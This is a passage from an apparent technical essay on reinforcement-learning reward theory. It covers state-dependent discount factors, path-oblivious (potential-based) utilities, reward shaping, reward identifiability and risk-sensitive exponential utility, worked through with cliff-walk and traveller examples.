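The algorithm that Bowling and colleagues give for finding r and γ starts by sorting the empty history, the single steps and the doubled steps, as described earlier. It then finds the gamble between the worst and the best of these histories that is exactly as good as each of the others. These break-even probabilities are utilities, and subtracting the empty history's value from all of them makes u(ε) = 0. The reward of a step is u(t), and its factor is

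γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1,

which follows from u(t·t) = u(t) + γ(t)u(t).

For example, suppose there are two steps, a and b, and the agent's answers give the second row of this table.

| | b twice | b | Nothing | a | a twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even chance of the best | 0 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 | 1 |
| Utility | −2/5 | −1/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

The rewards are 2/5 for a and −1/5 for b. The factors are (3/5)/(2/5) − 1 = 1/2 for a and (−2/5)/(−1/5) − 1 = 1 for b. With k steps to learn about, sorting takes on the order of k log k comparisons. (The search for break-even points needs a correction, because as printed it can try probabilities above 1. Repeatedly halving the interval works.)

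The breakdown of this formula at u(t) = 0, where it gives 0/0, is a common problem, since in many tasks most steps earn nothing until the goal. Even when u(t) is merely small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the break-even points. The formula also assumes that the agent can repeat the step at once. Bowling and colleagues allow any sequence of observations and actions as a history, but a traveller who has just driven from home to town can't do so again without going back. All three difficulties disappear if some other future τ with a utility well away from zero can follow t, because

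γ(t) = [u(t·τ) − u(t)]/u(τ).

If waiting has reward 0, for instance, and waiting followed by a is worth 1/5, then the factor for waiting is (1/5)/(2/5) = 1/2.

### A walk along a cliff

A single discount factor is much easier to work with than one for each step, so it matters whether reasonable preferences ever need more than one. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* argues that they do, with the example of an agent that walks along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, high, middle and low. At each step the agent can stay on its path or jump down one level, but it can't climb back up. The example assigns these utilities:

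| Starting path | What the agent does | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| High | Stays high forever | 50 |
| High | Stays high for one step, then jumps down twice | 60 |
| High | Jumps down twice at once | 70 |
| Middle | Stays in the middle forever | 0 |
| Middle | Stays in the middle for one step, then jumps down | 70 |
| Middle | Jumps down at once | 80 |
| Low | Stays low forever | 100 |

Now suppose a fixed factor γ < 1 applies to every step. Staying high for one step reduces the value of the double jump from 70 to 60, so the reward for that step must be 60 − 70γ. Likewise, the reward for a step along the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, which is larger by 10(1 − γ). Repeated forever, this advantage adds up to 10(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) = 10. With γ = 0.9, for example, staying in the middle forever is worth −20 and staying high forever is worth −30. Every such factor therefore makes the middle path 10 better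 than the high one, when it should be 50 worse.

The conclusion holds even without comparing an agent that starts on the high path with one that starts on the middle path, a choice no agent faces. From the high path, jumping down twice is 20 better than staying forever. Taking one more high step first reduces the advantage to 10, because one high step followed by staying high forever is the same as staying high forever. The discount factor for a high step is therefore 1/2. From the middle path, jumping down is 80 better than staying, and taking one more middle step first reduces the advantage to 70, so the factor there is 7/8, and no fixed discount factor can equal both.

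Factors that depend on the state and action fit all seven utilities:

| Step | Reward | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 |
| High to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0.875 |
| Middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 |

For instance, one high step followed by the double jump is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. Delaying the jump by one more step lowers the total to 55, and by two more to 52.5, approaching the 50 for never jumping.

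Pitis observes that these utilities don't look irrational at a glance, but a stronger defence is that an additive agent could have them. Suppose the rewards in the table are undiscounted, but the walk ends with probability 1/2 after each step along the high path, 1/8 after each step along the middle path, and 1/10 after any other step. The expected totals then equal the seven utilities. A designer who leaves these risks out of the model has to put them into the discount factors, and a single factor can't represent three different risks.

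### Factors above 1

A chance of continuing can't exceed 1, but nothing in the memorylessness theorem stops a multiplier from doing so. R. F. Meyer and Larry Epstein derived recursions of the same form and concluded that the factor is never above 1. As *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* reconstructs it, their argument has four premises:

1. The agent ranks endless trajectories directly, so each of them has a utility.
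2. These utilities all lie between two fixed bounds.
3. Every sequence of steps counts as a trajectory, however unlikely.
4. The agent isn't indifferent among all trajectories, so some trajectory τ has a utility other than 0.

Suppose some step has a factor m > 1. By the third premise, repeating the step forever is a trajectory, and by the first it has a utility. The step's reward must then be 0, since otherwise the rewards r, mr, m²r, … would have no finite sum. Putting n copies of the step in front of τ therefore gives a trajectory with utility mⁿu(τ). This is unbounded as n grows, which contradicts the second premise.

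The argument doesn't need the step's reward. If two trajectories differ in utility, putting n copies of the step in front of both multiplies the difference by mⁿ, which is enough to violate the bounds.

Pitis rejects the first premise, because in the 2019 framework the agent ranks prospects, in which chance is still unresolved, and a single trajectory need not have a finite utility. Suppose that an agent that tries to stay on the high path slips down to the middle half the time, and that the factor for trying is 1.2. If it slips, it jumps to the low path at once, which is worth 80. Its utility U satisfies

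U = 25 + 1.2(½U + ½ × 80),

so U = 182.5. Staying high forever would earn an infinite total, but it has probability zero. The chance of still being on the high path halves at each step while the weight on the future grows by only 1.2, so their product shrinks by a factor of 0.6.

Pitis also rejects the third premise. Even if every plausible trajectory must have a bounded utility, an agent has no reason to rank impossible ones. For example, a chess program does not need to rank a game in which White plays the pawn move e4 on every turn.

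Pitis doesn't attack the second premise, but it seems to me the weakest because it also excludes undiscounted sums. If each step has reward 1 and factor 1, then n steps are worth n, which exceeds any fixed bound when n is large enough. Anyone who accepts undiscounted sums over arbitrarily long tasks has already given up bounded utility, so they can't use this argument against factors greater than 1.

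Horizon continuity is the axiom that following a policy for n steps and then switching must approach following it forever as n grows. It allows individual discount factors above 1 as long as the distant future eventually stops mattering. Pitis proves that, in a process with finitely many states and under a mild condition on the range of available utilities, the expected product of the factors along any stationary policy must shrink to zero.

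### The right best policy with the wrong discount factor

Fixed discounting has a partial defence. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* proves that if some stationary policy is optimal, then for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1 there is a reward function that makes the same policy optimal under that fixed γ. Let U*(s) be the agent's true utility from state s under the optimal policy, and let U*(s, a) be its utility if it takes action a first. The reward is

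R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)].

Adding γE[U*(s′)] back gives U*(s, a), so in the new process, taking any action and then behaving optimally has its true utility. The best action in every state is therefore unchanged. Pitis calls the result the *optimizing MDP*, and for each γ it is the only MDP that reproduces these utilities.

The cliff shows what can go wrong with other policies. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives a reward of −3 for staying high and −2 for either jumping from high to middle or staying in the middle. If an agent on the high path never reaches the low path, it can stay high forever, which is worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30 in the new process, or jump once and stay in the middle forever, which is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20. Jumping is therefore better in the new process, but by the true utilities staying high is worth 50 and jumping once is worth −2.

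For an agent that stays on one path forever, Pitis's general error formula reduces to

U − V = (γ − m)/(1 − m) × (V* − V),

where V is the policy's value in the new process, V* is the optimal value and m is the true factor for staying on the path. On the high path, m = 0.5 and V* = 70, so the error is 0.8 × 100 = 80, the distance from −30 to 50. The error vanishes for an optimal policy and grows with the distance from it. When the true factor is larger than γ, the new process makes a bad policy look better than it is.

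This is a serious limitation, since agents seldom find the best policy in a complicated environment. The construction is also little use for design, because computing the reward requires U*, so the designer must already have solved the problem. It is more relevant to interpreting behaviour, because it implies that if the rewards are unknown, optimal behaviour is compatible with every discount factor below 1. *What is your discount factor?*, by Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, studies how to infer the factor of an agent that optimises a discounted reward in a finite process. This inference can succeed only if something besides the optimal policy constrains the rewards.

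### When the steps never end

The theorems about sums concern finite trajectories, but many agents have no last step. One difficulty is that even two options at each step give uncountably many endless trajectories, while the VNM theorem in its original form covers only countably many outcomes. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if every trajectory L might yield is at least as good as M, then L is at least as good as M, and the same holds with "at most" in place of "at least".

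The other difficulty is how to define the total. The obvious choice is the limit of the totals after n steps. If rewards never exceed some size b and γ is a constant below 1, this limit always exists, because everything after the first n steps contributes at most γⁿb/(1 − γ). Without discounting, there may be no limit. For example, the totals for rewards of 1, −1, 1, −1, … alternate between 1 and 0. The total can also be infinite if the weights fall too slowly. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward of 1 at every step gives 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without bound. For endless problems, Moghimi and colleagues therefore use general weights only up to a planning horizon, then switch to a constant discount factor and bound the resulting loss.

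Bowling and colleagues compare policies over finite horizons, which avoids taking limits. Under their rule, a policy π is at least as good as a policy π′ if there is some N such that, for every n ≥ N, the agent likes the first n steps under π at least as much as the first n steps under π′. They use the same rule for preferences and for total rewards, so the Markov reward theorem applies at each horizon separately.

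The rule gives sensible answers in many cases where totals are infinite. If one policy earns 1.2 per step on average and another earns 1, the gap between their totals grows by about 0.2 per step, so the first eventually stays ahead. Bowling and colleagues prove this for any two policies whose long-run averages exist and differ. They also prove that when the averages are equal, the rule ranks the policy with the larger *bias* higher, provided both biases exist. A policy's bias is the limit of its total after subtracting the average at each step.

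But some policies never settle into an order. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives an example in which an agent makes one choice and then has no further influence. One option yields the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other yields c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, where c is a number between 0 and 2. With c = 1, the running totals are:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
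| First option | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Second option | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The lead changes at every step, so neither option ever stays at least as good as the other from some point on. An agent can have complete preferences over all lotteries on finite trajectories and still be unable to compare two policies under this rule.

### Average reward and its refinements

One could instead rank policies by average reward alone. Both of Jonsson's options average 1 per step, so they tie, and they would still tie if c were a million, because the rewards in any finite number of steps don't affect the average. Average reward is therefore a poor account of the preferences of an agent that cares about each step, although it is the most studied criterion for undiscounted problems.

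Jonsson examines a criterion between these two, *average overtaking*, which averages the differences between the running totals. In the example, the first option's lead alternates between 2 − c and −c, with an average of 1 − c, so the first option is better when c is less than 1 and the second is better when c is more than 1. This threshold makes sense because the second option is the first delayed by one step, with a reward of c during the delay, and the first option's average reward per step is 1.

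Jonsson derives the criterion from five axioms for streams of expected rewards:

- An improvement at any step makes a stream better.
- Swapping the rewards at two steps makes no difference, which rules out discounting.
- If one stream, cut off after n steps, is better than another for all sufficiently large n, then it is at least as good overall.
- Putting the same reward in front of two streams preserves their order, as in Koopmans's stationarity.
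- Adding the same stream to both, step by step, preserves their order.

In a process with finitely many states and actions, any stationary policy that is best among stationary policies under such a ranking is also best among them by average overtaking. If the ranking also satisfies a continuity condition and can compare all streams from stationary policies, it agrees with average overtaking on all of them. The limitation to such streams is hard to avoid, because Jonsson cites a proof that nobody can explicitly define a ranking that satisfies even the first two axioms and compares every pair of endless sequences of zeros and ones. The axioms take the rewards as given, so they complement the additivity theorem, which derives rewards from preferences over finite trajectories.

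Another approach is to discount by a factor δ and let δ approach 1. In Jonsson's example, the discounted advantage of the first option is 2/(1 + δ) − c, which approaches the same 1 − c. In a finite process, taking the limit is unnecessary. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) restates David Blackwell's result that some stationary policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1, and that any such policy also has the highest average reward. How close δ must be to 1 depends on the process. With c = 1.05, the second option is better once δ exceeds about 0.905, but with c = 1.01 the threshold is about 0.980. The threshold approaches 1 as c falls towards 1, so no single discount factor is high enough for every process.

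## Path-obliviousness: when only the start and end states matter

*Path-obliviousness* is the strictest of the three axioms that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add to the VNM axioms. It requires the utility of a trajectory to depend only on the states where it starts and ends. A traveller with additive preferences can prefer a scenic road to a motorway that connects the same two towns, but path-obliviousness rules this out.

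### The axiom and the theorem

Let L and M be lotteries over trajectories that start from a state s₁, and let L′ and M′ be lotteries over trajectories that start from a state s₂. Suppose that L′ gives every final state the same probability as L does, and that M′ gives every final state the same probability as M does. Path-obliviousness requires that, for any lotteries N and K and any probability p,

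pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)K

exactly when

pL′ + (1 − p)N ≿ pM′ + (1 − p)K.

Additivity lets us replace a shared past without changing the ranking. Path-obliviousness lets us replace everything except the final state.

Additivity follows from path-obliviousness. Suppose τ₁ and τ₂ end in the same state, and A and B are lotteries that start there. Then τ₁·A and τ₂·A lead to the same final states with the same probabilities, and so do τ₁·B and τ₂·B. Replacing τ₁ with τ₂ is therefore a special case of what path-obliviousness allows.

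The agent must also be indifferent between any two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ that start and end in the same states. If p = 1, L = M′ = τ₁ and M = L′ = τ₂, the axiom requires that τ₁ ≿ τ₂ exactly when τ₂ ≿ τ₁. By completeness, at least one of these holds, so both do.

The theorem assumes that there is a state s₀ from which the agent can reach every other state. In that case, a ranking satisfies the VNM axioms and path-obliviousness if and only if there is a *potential function* φ, with one number for each state, such that

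u(τ) = φ(end of τ) − φ(start of τ)

is an expected utility for the ranking.

To construct φ, start with the additive utility u that the additivity theorem supplies. Set φ(s₀) = 0, and let φ(s) be the utility of any trajectory from s₀ to s. All such trajectories are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one we use. Now let τ lead from s to s′, and let τ₀ lead from s₀ to s. The combined trajectory τ₀·τ leads from s₀ to s′, so

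φ(s′) = u(τ₀·τ) = u(τ₀) + u(τ) = φ(s) + u(τ),

and therefore u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s). Conversely, if utility has this form, replacing L and M with L′ and M′ adds p[φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)] to both sides of the comparison, which can't change their order. The function φ is unique up to positive affine transformation.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call the assumption about s₀ a simplification, but the theorem can fail without it. In a variant of an earlier example, three unconnected towns replace the three roads, and a traveller can reach hotels A and B from town 1, B and C from town 2, and C and A from town 3. As before, the trip from 1 to A has utility 1 and the other five trips have utility 0. These preferences satisfy the axiom because any two towns share only one hotel, so the axiom never involves comparing two different outcomes from two different towns. But the five trips with utility 0 would require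 φ to be the same for all three towns and all three hotels, so the sixth trip would also have utility 0. If a traveller could reach all three towns from a common starting point, these preferences would violate the axiom.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, use nearly the same assumption for discounted rewards, but also require that the agent be able to stay in s₀ for a step. With discounting, they compare only routes of equal length, and the agent can lengthen a shorter route to match another by waiting at the start.

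For an agent that always starts from s₀, a much simpler condition is enough. If the agent satisfies the VNM axioms for trips from s₀ and is indifferent between any two trips that end in the same state, its utility is a function φ of the end state. A step from s to s′ always adds φ(s′) − φ(s), so utility is automatically additive over steps.

### Loops and delays

The traveller with utilities 1, 0, 1 and 0 for scenic-good, scenic-poor, motorway-good and motorway-poor satisfies the axiom, with φ equal to 1 for the good hotel and 0 for both home and the poor hotel. φ(town) depends on how she values stopping in town, since her utilities for complete trips don't determine it. If she is indifferent between ending the trip there and a gamble with a 2/5 chance of the good hotel and a 3/5 chance of the poor one, then φ(town) = 2/5. The rewards are then 2/5 for either road, 3/5 for the good hotel and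 −2/5 for the poor hotel. The traveller with utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 violates the axiom because she values scenic-good more than motorway-good, although both trips end in the good hotel.

A trajectory that returns to its starting state has utility φ(s) − φ(s) = 0, so a day out that ends at home has zero utility, however enjoyable it was. Driving round the block a hundred times before going to the hotel is as good as going straight there, unless the delay affects which hotel the traveller ends up in. The term "potential" comes from physics, where the work needed to lift something against gravity depends on the height gained, not on the path.

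The route can still affect an agent's choices by changing the probabilities of the end states. If the car may break down on the scenic road and never reach the good hotel, the path-oblivious traveller should take the motorway.

The formula subtracts φ(start) only because every empty trajectory has a utility of 0. The agent can't choose where it starts, so the subtraction never affects its decisions.

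A potential function is also compact. A process with 100 states and four actions can have up to 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 transitions, and an additive utility may give each its own reward. A path-oblivious utility needs only 100 numbers, one potential for each state.

### Chess, swimming and gymnastics

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples where only the final result matters, and gymnastics, figure skating and diving as examples where how it is reached matters too.

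Chess is path-oblivious if the final state records the result. A win after a queen sacrifice counts as much as a win by collecting pawns, and the sacrifice matters only because it changes the chance of winning. The state has to include more than the arrangement of the pieces, because a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, and the board doesn't show how often it has occurred.

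Swimming is a less convincing example. A swimmer who covers a length in 50 seconds and one who takes 60 both finish at the wall. If the state contains only the swimmer's position, path-obliviousness requires indifference between the two swims, but a racer prefers the faster one. If the state also contains the time on the clock, the swims end in different states, and φ can be higher for the faster one. But the clock never returns to an earlier reading, so no state recurs and the axiom has no loops to restrict. φ also needs more values, since 50 positions and 600 clock readings make 30,000 states instead of 50. If the swimmer only wants to minimise her expected time, an additive utility can describe her preferences using position alone and a reward of −1 per second.

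Other downsides of reaching a goal raise the same problem. A robot that fetches a cup of coffee may drain its battery, break a vase, or cut through a room that its owner has told it to avoid. An ordinary description of the final state includes the battery level and the broken vase, so φ can depend on them. But the forbidden room may look the same afterward, so a path-oblivious robot has no reason to avoid it unless the state also records that the robot broke the rule.

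Gymnastics becomes path-oblivious if the state includes the judges' marks so far. Whether an activity is path-oblivious therefore depends as much on the description of the state as on the activity.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Differences in potential are also used to help reinforcement learning agents learn. An agent that receives a reward only at a distant goal may wander for a long time before learning anything, so designers often add small rewards for progress. Careless additions can change what the agent learns to do. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. It got a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

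Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to add rewards without changing which policies are optimal. *Potential-based reward shaping* adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and φ is a function of the designer's choice. Over n steps, the discounted additions come to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀),

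because the intermediate terms cancel. In an endless process with γ below 1 and φ bounded, γⁿφ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. Every policy then loses the same amount, φ(s₀), so their order stays the same. Individual steps round a loop can still have positive shaping rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out, but no policy can come out ahead by looping.

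The γ in front of φ(s′) is essential. If a designer adds φ(s′) − φ(s) instead and the agent discounts by γ, the agent gains 1 by moving from potential 0 to potential 1 and loses only γ by moving back on the next step. It therefore gains 1 − γ by returning to where it started. *World Potential Model* (2026) has an objective that works out to a discounted sum of this kind, with a factor ρ. It compares two trajectories that end at the same potential. One passes through potentials 1, 1, 1 and scores 1, while the other passes through 0, 0, 1 and scores ρ². With ρ = 1/2, the scores are 1 and 1/4. A designer may want this difference, since it rewards early progress, but it shows that an objective built from potentials need not be path-oblivious.

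Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition to the reward other than potential-based shaping can change the optimal policy in some environment. Jenner and colleagues extended this result to designers who know which transitions are possible, such as which squares of a grid are adjacent. Potential-based shaping is still the only addition guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy if the designer can't rule out that the agent can choose between any two of the possible next states.

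Without discounting, shaping adds φ(end) − φ(start), which is the entire utility of a path-oblivious agent. This can change decisions only if the possible end states differ in φ. As we saw, the additive traveller's complete trips have the same utilities whether the rewards for her roads and hotels are 2, 0, 1 and 0 or 1, −1, 2 and 1. Shaping with a potential of −1 for town and 0 for every other state turns the first set of rewards into the second, and the totals stay the same because every complete trip starts and ends at potential 0. But if the poor hotel had potential 4, scenic-poor would be worth 6 and she would choose it over scenic-good.

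For tasks that end, the usual safeguard is to give every terminal state a potential of zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why with an example of two goals that have rewards of 0 and 100 and potentials of 10 and 1,000. If the goal with no reward has the potential of 1,000, then without discounting, reaching it gives a return of 1,000 after shaping, while reaching the better goal gives 110.

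Shaping can make a task much easier even though it leaves the best policy the same. Suppose φ(s) is the value of behaving optimally from s. After shaping, the expected immediate reward is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any worse one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. In practice the designer doesn't know this φ and uses a rough guess, such as minus the distance to the goal. The theorem doesn't establish how much a guess will help. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to φ improved learning with neural networks, although in theory this doesn't change the ranking of policies.

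### How far preferences determine rewards

Shaping changes the rewards without changing the best policy, so watching an agent behave optimally isn't enough to recover the original rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what different kinds of evidence reveal about the rewards, assuming unlimited data and an endless discounted process. The first row of the table gives the uniqueness part of the additivity theorem, and the rest gives three of their results.

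| Evidence | Changes to the rewards that it can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Ranking of lotteries over all trajectories, including unfinished and empty ones | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| Ranking of lotteries over complete trajectories from the initial states | The same, and shaping with a φ that is equal in all initial states |
| Choices of an agent that makes random mistakes, but fewer when they cost more | Shaping with any φ, and moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action while keeping its average |
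| All optimal policies | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |

The frequency of the mistakes in the third row shows how much worse one action is than another, provided the formula linking the two is known. Perfect behaviour reveals only which action is best. If the additive traveller always takes the scenic road and the good hotel, her roads might have rewards of 2 and 0 or of 100 and 0, so an observer can't tell whether she would give up the scenic road for a better hotel.

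Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward function leads to the same decision. It can become a problem when someone uses the inferred rewards in a new environment. Suppose a road leads to a northern or a southern town with equal probability. The reward could be 4 for arriving in the north and 0 for arriving in the south, or the reverse. The average is 2 in both cases, so the agent behaves the same way. If the southern branch closes and the road always leads north, taking it is worth 4 under the first set of rewards and 0 under the second.

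Shaping is harmless when the transition probabilities change, but not when the discount factor does. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 1/2 can take a reward of 1 now, or get 0 now and 1.5 one step later. Waiting is worth 0.75, so the agent takes the 1. Shaping can change the rewards for waiting to 1 and then −0.5, which are also worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 to this agent. But to an agent that doesn't discount, waiting is worth 1.5 with the original rewards and 0.5 with the new ones, so it would wait with the original rewards and take the 1 with the new ones.

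Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider agents that make random mistakes in tasks of limited length, and a planner who uses a constant discount factor. In nearly all such tasks, if the agent and the planner give different relative weights to the next step, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in the agent but has a different optimal policy for the planner. Human discounting seems closer to hyperbolic than to constant, so someone who infers a person's rewards from their behaviour and then plans with a constant factor may choose the wrong policy, even with unlimited data.

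### The four classes of preferences

Each class in the table below contains the one beneath it. Discounted sums belong in the memoryless class. The counts in brackets are for the earlier twenty-stage example, where both options at each stage lead to the same next state. A path-oblivious agent is indifferent among all 1,048,576 complete trajectories in that example, because they share the same start and end states.

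| Axiom added to VNM | Form of utility | Numbers needed | What it newly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any u(τ) | One per trajectory (1,048,576) | Nothing further |
| Memorylessness | u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0 | Two per transition (80) | A past that changes which future is better, such as wanting one treat per trip |
| Additivity | u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ) | One per transition (40) | A past that changes how much better one future is, such as having seen part one of a film |
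| Path-obliviousness | u(τ) = φ(end) − φ(start) | One per state (21) | A preference between two routes with the same start and end, such as the scenic road over the motorway |

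## Attitudes to risk: what remains when the total is not valued linearly

An agent that maximises an expected sum of rewards is *risk-neutral*, meaning it judges a gamble only by its average return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble averages 5.5, so the agent must choose it, even though its designer may well have wanted the safe policy.

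Per-step rewards can make an agent that maximizes expected return averse to risk within a step, but not across steps. Suppose each step is a day, and the reward is the square root of that day's income. A day that pays $36 for certain has a reward of 6, while a day that pays $100 or nothing with equal chances has an expected reward of 5, so the agent takes the sure $36. Now suppose a coin toss determines the agent's income over two days. If the toss decides whether both days pay $100 or neither does, the agent ends up with $200 or nothing. If it decides only which day pays $100, the agent ends up with $100 for certain. Both arrangements have an expected return of 10, so the agent is indifferent between them.

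Discounting makes the agent risk-seeking about when a reward arrives. With a discount factor of 1/2, a reward of 16 that arrives after two steps is worth 4. If it arrives after either one step or three, with equal chances, it is worth (8 + 2)/2 = 5. The agent therefore prefers the uncertain delay, although the average delay is the same.

### Does discounting imply risk neutrality?

There is an argument that risk neutrality comes with discounting itself and is not only a convention of reinforcement learning. Sobel (2024) considers preferences over random streams of payments, treated as vectors so that they can be added. He assumes that the ranking of streams is complete, transitive and continuous, that the agent isn't indifferent among all streams, and that a less familiar axiom, *decomposition*, holds. He proves that the utility is then a weakly monotonic function of a linear function of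 the stream, and that it can be linear if and only if the converse of decomposition also holds. Sobel had earlier concluded that an agent whose preferences satisfy discounting axioms, and who also has a VNM utility, must be risk-neutral.

An agent with linear utility cannot be risk-averse, as a single toss of a fair coin shows. Let H be a bet that pays 1 on heads and T a bet that pays 1 on tails. An agent that cares only about the probabilities of payoffs is indifferent between them. If its utility is linear, it remains indifferent when H is added to each bet, so H + H is as good as H + T. But H + H pays 2 or nothing with equal chances, while H + T always pays 1, so a risk-averse agent would prefer H + T.

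A risk-averse agent has an obvious reason to reject this, because a bet on heads offsets a bet on tails but adds to the risk of another bet on heads. The VNM axioms don't require the agent to accept it, because they involve mixing lotteries by probability, not adding their payments.

Sobel finds that without the converse of decomposition, preferences can be consistent with discounting but not risk-neutral. This exception is narrow. A weakly monotonic function can be flat in places, so the agent may be indifferent between two streams that the linear function ranks differently, but it can't strictly prefer the lower-ranked one.

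### Exponential utility of the return

Suppose a sum of rewards R correctly ranks trajectories that are certain to occur, but the agent isn't risk-neutral about R. Its utility U is then some increasing function f(R). For example, if U = 1 − 2^(−R), each extra unit of return halves the gap between U and 1.

If a step has reward r and the rest of the trajectory has return R′, then

1 − 2^(−(r + R′)) = (1 − 2^(−r)) + 2^(−r)(1 − 2^(−R′)).

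This is an affine-reward utility. A step with reward r contributes 1 − 2^(−r) and multiplies the utility of everything after it by 2^(−r). The multiplier is always positive, so the preferences are memoryless by the theorem of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. They are not additive, because the multiplier equals 1 only when r = 0.

Past rewards only add a constant to the return R, and adding a constant doesn't change which gambles an agent with utility f(R) = 1 − 2^(−R) prefers. Economists measure risk aversion by the ratio −f″/f′ (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023, *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*). For this utility function, the ratio is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at every R.

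This function gives the additive traveller's returns of 3, 2, 1 and 0 utilities of 7/8, 3/4, 1/2 and 0. The good hotel now adds 1/2 to her utility after the motorway but only 1/8 after the scenic road. In the exchange test, an even chance of scenic-poor and motorway-good has an expected utility of (3/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.625, while an even chance of scenic-good and motorway-poor has an expected utility of (7/8 + 0)/2 = 0.4375. The average return is 1.5 in both cases, but she would rather have one good thing in each outcome than both in the same outcome. Experimenters have looked for this preference in people.

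The *certainty equivalent* of a lottery is the sure return that the agent likes equally well. For the two coin flips, it is about 1.42 and 0.83. For exponential utility, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz approximate it by the average return minus half the risk aversion times the variance. This gives 1.41 and 0.72, which is accurate for the small risk but rough for the large one.

Most functions of the return are not memoryless, so an agent's ranking of the same two futures can depend on the reward it has already collected. Suppose the traveller cares only about reaching a return of 3, and in town she can take a sure reward of 1 or toss a coin for 3 or nothing. If she has already collected 2 on the scenic road, she prefers the sure reward because it guarantees that she reaches the target. If she came by the motorway and has nothing, she prefers the coin because only the coin gives her a chance. The utility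 √R from the earlier example of incomes over two years is also not memoryless, though the effect is milder, with the agent becoming more willing to gamble as its total grows.

### Independence in both directions

Memorylessness makes the ranking of futures independent of the past. Now add the opposite requirement, that the ranking of pasts is independent of the future that follows them, and suppose that any trajectory can follow any other, as in a process with a single state. For all trajectories σ and τ, we then have

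u(σ·τ) = u(σ) + m(σ)u(τ) and u(σ·τ) = u(τ) + n(τ)u(σ),

where m and n are positive. The first equation is the formula for memoryless preferences, and the second follows from the same proof with past and future exchanged. Setting them equal and separating the variables, as for two-part outcomes in the older theory, gives m(σ) = 1 + k·u(σ) for some constant k. The first equation then becomes

1 + k·u(σ·τ) = [1 + k·u(σ)][1 + k·u(τ)].

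When k = 0, utility is a plain sum. Otherwise it is a product in disguise, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. This is possible because each factor equals a multiplier and is therefore positive. If k is negative, give each step the reward −ln[1 + k·u(t)]. These rewards add up to a return R, and

u = (1 − e^(−R))/|k|,

which is averse to risk. If k is positive, the rewards are ln[1 + k·u(t)] and u = (e^R − 1)/k, which is fond of risk. Additive and exponential utility are the only possibilities.

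The traveller with utilities 5, 2, 1 and 0, for whom k = 1, is risk-loving. If the scenic road has a reward of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, the good hotel 1 and the other two steps 0, her returns are the base-2 logarithms of 1 + u.

This is the multiplicative utility of Keeney and Raiffa, except that their theory gives each part of an outcome its own utility function, while here the same u applies to every piece of a trajectory. That is why the logarithms are Markov rewards. If steps can join only at matching states, the argument gives a separate constant k for each state. Two states must have the same constant if a step leads from the first to the second, some past ending in the first has nonzero utility, and some future from each has nonzero utility.

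### What working backwards can optimise

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) reaches the same two kinds of utility by asking which summaries of the return, such as its mean, its median or the average of its worst tenth, an agent can maximise exactly by dynamic programming. The processes it studies are undiscounted and have a fixed number of steps. To make the method as powerful as possible, the paper lets it carry the full probability distribution of the future return back from each step to the one before. In each state, the method picks the action whose distribution scores highest on the chosen summary.

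This method finds the optimum in every process only if the summary has two properties. The first is *independence*, much like the VNM axiom. It is necessary because the method selects an action in one state regardless of what may happen in others. The second is the *translation* property, which requires that adding the same sure amount to two distributions not reverse their order. It is necessary because the method selects an action regardless of the rewards the agent will have collected by then.

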